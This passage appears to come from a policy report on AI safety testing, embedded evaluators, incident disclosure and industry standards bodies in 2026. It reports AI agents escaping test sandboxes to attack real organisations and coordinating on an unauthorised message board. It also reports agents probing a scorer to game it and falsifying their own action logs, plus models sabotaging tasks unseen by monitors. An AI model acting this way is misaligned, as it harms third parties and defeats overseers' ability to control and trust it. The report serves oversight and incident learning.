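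The benefits are harder to measure. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, though some tests, such as those for whistleblowing by a model, covered less familiar topics. The companies disagreed somewhat about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wanted more standard software for "future iterations". Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and each company knows little about using the other's models. They thought releasing test materials openly would reach more developers.

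It is unclear whether the two companies repeated the exercise in 2026. A different kind of cross-company test had taken place by late 2025. In a survey answer published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI listed Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, among the outside groups that tested its models before release. Microsoft could find problems before the public used a model, which the summer exchange could not do. No outside group had continuous access for more than three weeks. Microsoft is also a large investor in OpenAI and sells its models, so this is closer to a test by a business partner than by a rival.

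### Evaluators inside the company

Even a test shortly before release may come too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst harm could happen while a company is still using a model internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see through an API. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

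Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. When Anthropic and OpenAI committed to them in September 2026, Altman promised "employee-like access". By early December the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk from its models, including how far AI speeds up AI research | Six people with employee-like access; published an assessment on 5 November |
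| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrower access; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and attempts to break safeguards | Early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports planned |
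| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | Agreement announced; terms for the monitoring study preliminary |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, due to start in early December |

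Anthropic started first and gave more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can examine information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, then publish their conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

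METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

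OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. They can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models and training data, depending on what each assessor is studying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as "scoped". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

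In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, where they might learn about problems nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

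Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He is right about the access so far. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot may still lead to more access, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

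#### A rival or an embedded evaluator

A rival company has built frontier models and has private tests that an outside group may lack. But it knows only as much about its competitor's model as a customer does. An evaluator embedded at the competitor can ask the engineers who trained the model why it behaved strangely, and can check earlier versions to see when the behaviour began.

A rival that tests another company's model doesn't depend on that company for money, but it has conflicting incentives. It gains customers if the model looks unsafe, yet it also has a reason to be lenient because its own model is being tested in return. Readers can allow for the commercial motive, but they would find it much harder to detect a quiet agreement between the two companies to avoid harsh findings.

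Embedded evaluators don't sell competing models, but the company they evaluate chooses them and controls their access. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture may not meet this standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and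 approves the staff Transluce sends.

Testers differ most in what they can see. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, so a rival could never have had METR's access. Showing a rival unreleased models would also raise antitrust problems, because it would reveal future products. Rivals are better suited to testing how released models behave, while embedded evaluators are better suited to examining training and internal use.

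Because of the redactions, other companies also learn less from an embedded evaluator's report than they would from their own tests. METR could partly make up for this because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it used the same method at each, readers could compare the two companies without either seeing the other's secrets.

### Designing a joint test

Suppose A and B agree to test how readily their models help the attacker targeting the water company. They have to decide what to ask, how to set up the models, who scores the answers and who may publish the results.

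Asking both models the same questions can still favour one of them, depending on where the questions came from. In one of OpenAI's 2025 tests, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models ignore their instructions. Claude did well when OpenAI replayed those conversations to it, but it might have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios were slanted the other way, because their designers had Claude's known faults in mind. A and B could instead share a threat model and give each tester the same number of hours to find whatever makes the other's model help the attacker. This is a better way to find weaknesses, but the result depends on the testers' skill. A sensible exercise would first compare the models on a fixed set of questions, half from each company, and then run a timed search for weaknesses the questions missed.

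#### How a setting can reverse a ranking

Testers also have to choose a model's settings, which often include whether it reasons in writing before it answers. In one of its 2025 tests, OpenAI told models to act as maths tutors who must not give away the answer, then tried to talk them into revealing it. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted better than its models without reasoning, but the Claude models resisted better with reasoning switched off. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than the more powerful Opus 4 with reasoning on.

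The reasoning setting could change which company's model does better in a comparison. In an invented example, company A's model resists 95% of attempts with reasoning off and 80% with it on, while company B's resists 90%. A's model does better only if the tester turns reasoning off. Both results would be accurate, but if A's customers were evenly split between the settings, a reader who saw only one result would draw the wrong conclusion about half of them.

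Identical settings can be unfair too. Anthropic tested every model in software it had built for Claude, with a plain-text method for using tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. In a separate test, models tried to carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, so they looked more dangerous on the raw figures. But the software discarded the models' hidden reasoning after each step, which could have held back o3 and o4-mini in particular. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how capable each model was in this set-up. When they allowed for that, o4-mini stood out as better at hidden sabotage than they had expected.

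The choice of software matters more as models work on their own for longer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents. Such help keeps testers from accidentally handicapping the model, but it also lets the model's owner influence the test. A and B should each run the other's model once in the owner's recommended set-up and once in a shared one, and report both scores.

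#### Scoring and publication

Companies increasingly use AI models to score tests, because people can't read thousands of conversations. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to score OpenAI's models. It hid each model's name from Claude, though a model occasionally identified itself in its answers. OpenAI had more trouble with its automatic grader. It put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised forms, and Claude seemed slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting them. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The grader often marked a polite change of subject as a failure, and Claude changed the subject more often than OpenAI's models did.

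Small errors of this kind can distort a comparison when harmful answers are rare. Suppose A's and B's models each give 10 harmful answers in 1,000. If the grader catches all of these but also wrongly marks 1% of A's safe answers and 4% of B's as harmful, it will count about 20 harmful answers for A and 50 for B. B's model would look two and a half times as dangerous as A's, although the two are equally safe. To detect this, people from both companies should score a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

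They should also check why a model passed. OpenAI found that Claude sometimes resisted harmful requests in less common languages, apparently because it hadn't understood them. A later model with better language skills might understand the request and answer it.

The parties should agree on who may publish before anyone sees a score. The 2025 exchange was fairly open, since each company published its own findings after showing them to the other to catch misunderstandings. METR had less freedom with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. Transluce controls the text of its report on OpenAI, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

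A workable rule for A and B would let each publish its test results after a fixed period, such as 60 days. During that period, the model's owner could repair weaknesses and ask the tester to remove dangerous details. The tester could then state in general terms what it removed and whether the missing evidence affects its conclusions. If the owner can block publication altogether, the public is likely to hear mainly about the tests that went well.

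## Sharing lessons after an incident

In 2026, AI agents taking security tests got into the computer systems of real organisations. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum. The cases therefore show how quickly companies with a sharing agreement told others when something went wrong.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran with some safeguards off, as is common in such tests. In all but one of the cases below, the company also believed that its agents could not reach the open internet. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline of the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates of the company's own cases. Meta and Google described their cases in statements to journalists,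 with fewer dates.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: one website, in a contractor's test | No public date | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
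| OpenAI: outside accounts and services, in a test by Britain's AISI | Test began on 25 July | 3 August | No public date | 4 August |
| Meta: one company | No public date | Late July | No public date | 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No public date | 18 September |

In late July OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used a few outside accounts during other evaluations, and Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

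Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

Most of the delay in these cases came before the companies knew about the incidents. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case and six more days to publish all three. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions and might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked.

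Meta and Google spoke publicly only after the press had the story. The programmer Willison, quoting CNN, notes that a Meta spokesperson confirmed its case on Wednesday, 5 August, after The Information broke the news. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed its case after an article in The Wall Street Journal and said it had notified authorities. Google also made sure the three companies knew, according to a statement in Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, but the statement didn't say when.

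By then Google had known for about seven weeks. Its reason for not announcing the case, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that the model had stopped by itself each time and the company's safety checks had worked as intended. The model did behave better than some others, but it stopped only after entering three companies' systems. Other developers needed to know about the faulty test regardless of how well Google's model behaved.

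### One contractor and four customers

The security start-up Irregular ran the tests in every case in the table, including all three of Anthropic's, except the Hugging Face attack and the AISI test. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had connected the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases to Irregular by 7 August. In Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

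Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario. The scenario's fictional company shared a name with a real website, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. Irregular therefore argued that the companies' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". However, Anthropic described three scenarios, each with a different outcome.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right. Other developers mainly need to know the cause so they can check their own tests, but victims and anyone judging Irregular's work also need to know how many intrusions there were and when they happened. Irregular gave neither a total nor dates.

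Irregular also said it had waited to publish its post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. It published in August, but Google did not comment until 18 September, so either Irregular did not count Google as a relevant customer or its statement was wrong.

Warnings spread between the companies indirectly. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records two days later, and Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about a case involving OpenAI's models, and had told the other affected developers by the end of the month. One company's public statement thus led to discoveries at all four within about ten days. This is good evidence that sharing helps, though here it consisted of a public announcement followed by a contractor's notices to its customers. Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's post of 4 August mentions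 a private warning from one developer to another, through the FMF or otherwise.

The FMF agreement may not fit this kind of warning well. A contractor's badly configured test falls into none of its three categories, although what an agent did once it was online could count as a capability of concern. Irregular is not a party to the agreement, although it was the only organisation that could see that the same fault affected several customers.

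### What earlier sharing could have prevented

A warning shared only within OpenAI might have protected Hugging Face. Agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a cyber evaluation, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity caused a second alert on 5 July. The security team closed the routes it knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' notes to one another or understand why they mattered. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)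 concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI did promptly send one warning outside the company, telling the software maker JFrog on 6 July about a flaw that the agents had found in its product. There is an established routine for reporting software flaws, with an obvious recipient, but there was none for reporting that agents from separate tests had started to pool information.

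If OpenAI had told other developers about the late-May behaviour at the time, they could have searched their own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's later search suggests that knowing what to look for would have helped. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of the six. But Anthropic knew to look for unexpected internet access, and it identified all three incidents within two days.

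Anthropic could have found its April case with a similar search at the start of June, and Irregular could then have repaired the test for everyone. The repair would have come too late for Google, whose case happened in May. It might have prevented the cases at Meta and OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell because neither company has published the date of its Irregular incident.

A useful warning can be very short. "Check whether agents in your sealed tests can reach the internet" would have been enough to start a search, and it reveals nothing about a company's models or customers. An even simpler exchange could have prevented the Irregular cases. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. If both companies had signed a page describing the test environment, they would probably have found the mistake before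 the first run. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

### What the outside review added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

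Roughly 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, though the people who set the tasks had not realised this. A few agents took on organising others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the same coordinator.

The review also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first announced that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would disqualify them unless they had found the answers in the intended way. A company that read only the first explanation might respond by hiding its answers better, which would not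 address the agents' main motive.

Another finding was that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that the reviewers evaluated contained at least some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. This affects every company that investigates agents by reading their logs, because an investigator who treats such a log as a complete account of what happened could be wrong.

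According to OpenAI's summary, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the attack. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Other companies can apply this lesson immediately by looking for tasks that no model has solved and giving agents an acceptable way to give up on them.

#### The terms of the review

The opening pages of METR's report are a good template. They state who did the work, how long the researchers were on site, what data they had, what they could not examine and what OpenAI was allowed to remove. METR took no payment for the review but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the report's first page states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked.

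The reviewers also disclose weaknesses that readers could not have discovered themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they admit that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

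The review's biggest weakness is its scope, which OpenAI set. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out this limit. The review left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The outside researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's staff had failed to stop them. Readers have only OpenAI's account of the second question, which may matter more to other companies.

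A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted the sort of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. METR has since asked for something closer to this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to training data and the chance to run the models themselves.

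### A channel for near misses

OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports because their agents had broken into real systems. When an agent tries and fails, the company usually publishes no report, though another company could learn as much from the attempt. On 4 August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a Nvidia-led group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a channel for both kinds of event.

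Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft plan for SAFE, which would let organisations report incidents and near misses in confidence and would require prompt notice to anyone affected. Participants would then analyse the event together, looking at the model, its safeguards, the software around it, the monitoring and the people involved. SAFE could publish the results as tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other organisations to reuse. Its governing body would represent different parts of the industry, and no single company could control its findings.

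Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the article, explains why existing channels for reporting software flaws do not cover these events. When an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no faulty code to fix and nothing to add to a vulnerability catalogue. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. OpenAI's late-May observations would have been a good first report because they covered what agents had started to do as well as the flaw they had used.

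In August, SAFE was still a draft. The group had asked the wider AI community to help write its guidelines, and Infosecurity Magazine's report gives no opening date. The draft is strongest on telling victims promptly and analysing one fault across several companies, which were the weakest areas of the summer's disclosures. But a company may hesitate to describe a newly found weakness to a body backed by more than 120 organisations, even under a promise of confidentiality.

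MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has run a scheme for sharing lessons from AI incidents since October 2024. Organisations send it reports, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing the technical lessons to a group of trusted members. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so it is better suited to cases where an outsider manipulates a model than to cases where a company's own agent escapes from a test. SAFE would go further by arranging joint reviews and making sure victims hear about the incident.

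#### What aviation does differently

American aviation set up a confidential reporting system after one airline's safety warning failed to reach a competitor. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

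Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, alert the people who can fix urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities.

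SAFE borrows aviation's confidentiality and emphasis on learning. The FAA can also promise pilots that they won't lose their licences for reporting honestly, but SAFE, as an industry group, can't make such a promise on behalf of a regulator or a victim's lawyers. Its draft leaves existing legal duties in place.

Anonymity is much easier to protect in aviation, where thousands of crews make similar approaches every day. Only a few companies build frontier models, so if a report described a very capable unreleased model in a test by a particular contractor, most readers in the industry could guess the company. An AI incident reporting system would have to leave out more detail or wait until it could combine cases from several companies, and either would make its warnings less useful.

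The attack on Hugging Face would be an accident under aviation's rules and would need a full investigation. Google's case is harder to classify because Google says there was no harm, but unauthorised entry into a company's systems already wrongs that company. If Google counted it as a near miss, sharing it would be voluntary under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme.

### The order of work

Suppose that Company A's agent, while attacking a simulated water company in a test, has entered the network of a real one.

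A's staff should stop the test before they try to understand what happened. The response stalls at this point because alarming behaviour is normal in a hacking test, and Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag a lot of legitimate activity. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the strange activity to a test on 27 June and let the test continue. A rule that any unplanned contact with an outside system stops the run, whoever is on duty, would help. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it.

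Next, A should tell the water company, which can change its passwords without waiting for a full explanation. This can take time because A may not know whose system its agent entered or may get no reply, as Anthropic found with one of its three organisations. Companies may also wait until they are certain, but early contact can resolve the uncertainty. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen login details, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation, and both companies could see they were probably investigating the same attack.

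A should warn other developers and the contractor the same day. The first warning needs to include only the type of test, the unexpected behaviour and what to check. Confidentiality tends to delay this step, since a contractor has obligations to each customer and each customer wants to finish its own disclosure first. Even AISI, which has no customers to protect, detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later. A can prevent some of this delay if its contract lets the contractor warn every customer at once without naming A. The FMF also cautions against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, so the warning should not have to wait for the full report.

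The analysis takes longest. OpenAI published its report 37 days after connecting its agents with Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood had to return to OpenAI's offices twice to resolve questions about the data and get a more complete set. Analysis stalls when investigators lack records or permission to see them. Irregular recommends agreeing before an incident on the terms for sharing test transcripts, and A could choose its outside reviewers then too. The reviewers should be able to ask what the agent did and why A's staff missed earlier signs.

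Publication is the easiest step to put off, because outsiders can't ask about an incident they have never heard of. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, but set no deadline. A's report could follow AISI's, which named the models, described each type of incident, gave the times of detection and committed the institute to an independent review. A should also give the water company a publication date at first contact, so that someone outside A will notice if the report doesn't appear.

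## Governing the body that does the sharing

Google waited about seven weeks before it confirmed that its model had entered three companies' systems during a test. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google belongs to, had no power to require earlier confirmation. An industry body's power to do this depends on what its founders decide at the start: who may join, who pays, who votes, who sees the information, who checks the members, and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

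### Six decisions

Suppose Company A, Company B and four other developers set up a body to warn one another about attacks like the one on the water company. With only six members, each company knows who will read its warnings, so it can be frank. But the attacker can use any developer's model, so he may turn to an outside company that nobody has warned.

How members fund the body affects how firmly it can treat them. If all six pay the same, expelling one costs the body a sixth of its income. If they pay in proportion to revenue and A's share is 40%, the staff will be reluctant to accuse A of anything.

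Voting rules matter most when a proposal would hurt a member. If decisions must be unanimous, a company can block any rule that would delay its next model. If fewer votes are enough, one company can't block a rule alone, but the others could pass one whose main effect is to hold it back. Giving some votes to people outside the industry, such as those who run water companies, makes both abuses harder.

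The founders also have to decide whether the body's own staff will read the warnings. Staff who work for none of the members can remove a release date that another member shouldn't see, and may notice that two companies have reported the same attacker. But a jailbreak can then leak from the body as well as from the members.

The body can check that members keep their promises by relying on their own reports, letting them inspect one another, or sending in an auditor. Who hires the auditor matters, because one that the company being audited chooses and pays will want to be hired again.

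Penalties are the hardest part of governing the body. Suppose a rule requires working safeguards before release, and obeying it would cost company A $100 million in delayed sales. The body's harshest penalty is expulsion, which would deprive A of warnings worth $20 million a year to it. A would be better off financially breaking the rule and leaving, unless it expects to need the warnings for more than five years.

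Stronger penalties would fix this, but members would then tell the body less. American aviation avoids that problem by having NASA collect confidential reports while the FAA handles enforcement. AI companies may likewise need one body for sharing and another for discipline.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

The FMF is a US trade association. Its member companies fund it, and their representatives make up its board. US law allows trade associations to lobby, but the FMF has a policy against it. The policy separates the FMF's technical work from its members' political campaigns. The members still lobby for themselves, however, and an FMF brief can influence a law by supplying definitions that the law uses.

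The FMF can reject companies that don't meet its entry conditions, and it can hold members to the sharing agreement they signed. A member that used a rival's warning to build a better product would presumably breach that contract, and the rival might sue.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can require little of its members. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak may keep it to itself. The FMF can recommend thresholds and tests, but a member that ignores the advice risks little more than the other members' disapproval. The FMF has no inspectors, and it can't fine a member or delay a release. Everyone on its board represents a company that the FMF might have to discipline.

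These limits suit an exchange of warnings but make the FMF a poor place to set binding rules, which may be why three of its six members began planning a new body. Disagreement among the members may be another reason. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta belongs to the FMF, advised President Trump against the idea.

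### The plan for a Standards Authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei called on companies to coordinate, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for US brokers that writes rules for its members and can discipline them.

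#### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private non-profit, but it owes its power to Congress. In 1938 Congress let brokers form associations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Membership was voluntary, but the law let an association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made joining attractive. Without permission from Congress, that rule would have looked like a boycott. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities with the public. The main association became FINRA in 2007, when it took over much of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory work.

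FINRA's penalties have force because membership is compulsory. FINRA can demand a firm's records, question its staff, and fine, suspend or expel it. An expelled broker generally can't keep dealing with the public, whereas a company expelled from the FMF could keep selling its models but would stop receiving the other members' warnings.

The SEC in turn supervises FINRA. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and can reject them or change existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought a private body probably couldn't lawfully make such a decision without government review.

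#### What the plan keeps

The three companies first wanted federal oversight for their body too. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then went ahead without the government. The table compares FINRA with the plan as journalists have described it.

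| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Nobody; three companies are planning it |
| What its rules cover | How brokers treat customers and run their business | Testing before release, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors |
| Who reviews the rules | The SEC, after public comment | No government body |
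| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Not announced |
| Who pays | Mainly the firms it regulates | Not announced; Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry |
| Who governs it | A board with more public members than industry members | Not announced; the planners have considered well-known people for chief executive |

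The plan therefore keeps FINRA's tasks and probably its source of funding, but drops compulsory membership and the supervising regulator. Without them, the Standards Authority would need another way to make companies comply. Large customers or insurers might insist on its certificate. The founders could also use their commercial power. Google, for instance, rents computing power to other AI developers and could refuse to serve those without a certificate.

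Such a refusal would resemble the discount rule of 1938, but no act of Congress would authorize it, and a rejected developer could sue. Even a body with legal backing can lose such a suit. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a non-member broker without giving him a hearing. A standards body for AI would at least need to publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals.

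In early December 2026 the Standards Authority was still a plan, with no reported launch. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed working on a standards body with the other two companies, but the reports of its name and lack of government oversight come from unnamed sources cited by The Information. In July, when a version with government backing still looked likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such a regulator's success would depend on design choices. Most of those choices are still not public.

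### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control over its own models. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. A Reuters report carried by CNA gives the dates.

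| Layer | What the company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
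| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it easier to check whether a company has acted, since by January a journalist can ask each signatory for the name of its auditor. But some promises are weaker than others. The companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The order is also awkward, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has the standards he is supposed to check. A company could instead hire him in December to review a draft of them.

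Anthropic and OpenAI had a head start because both already worked with outside evaluators. It is unclear whether those arrangements satisfy the accord. For example, Apollo's work at OpenAI concerns whether models secretly act against their developers, while the accord also covers biological and chemical threats.

#### Who checks the companies

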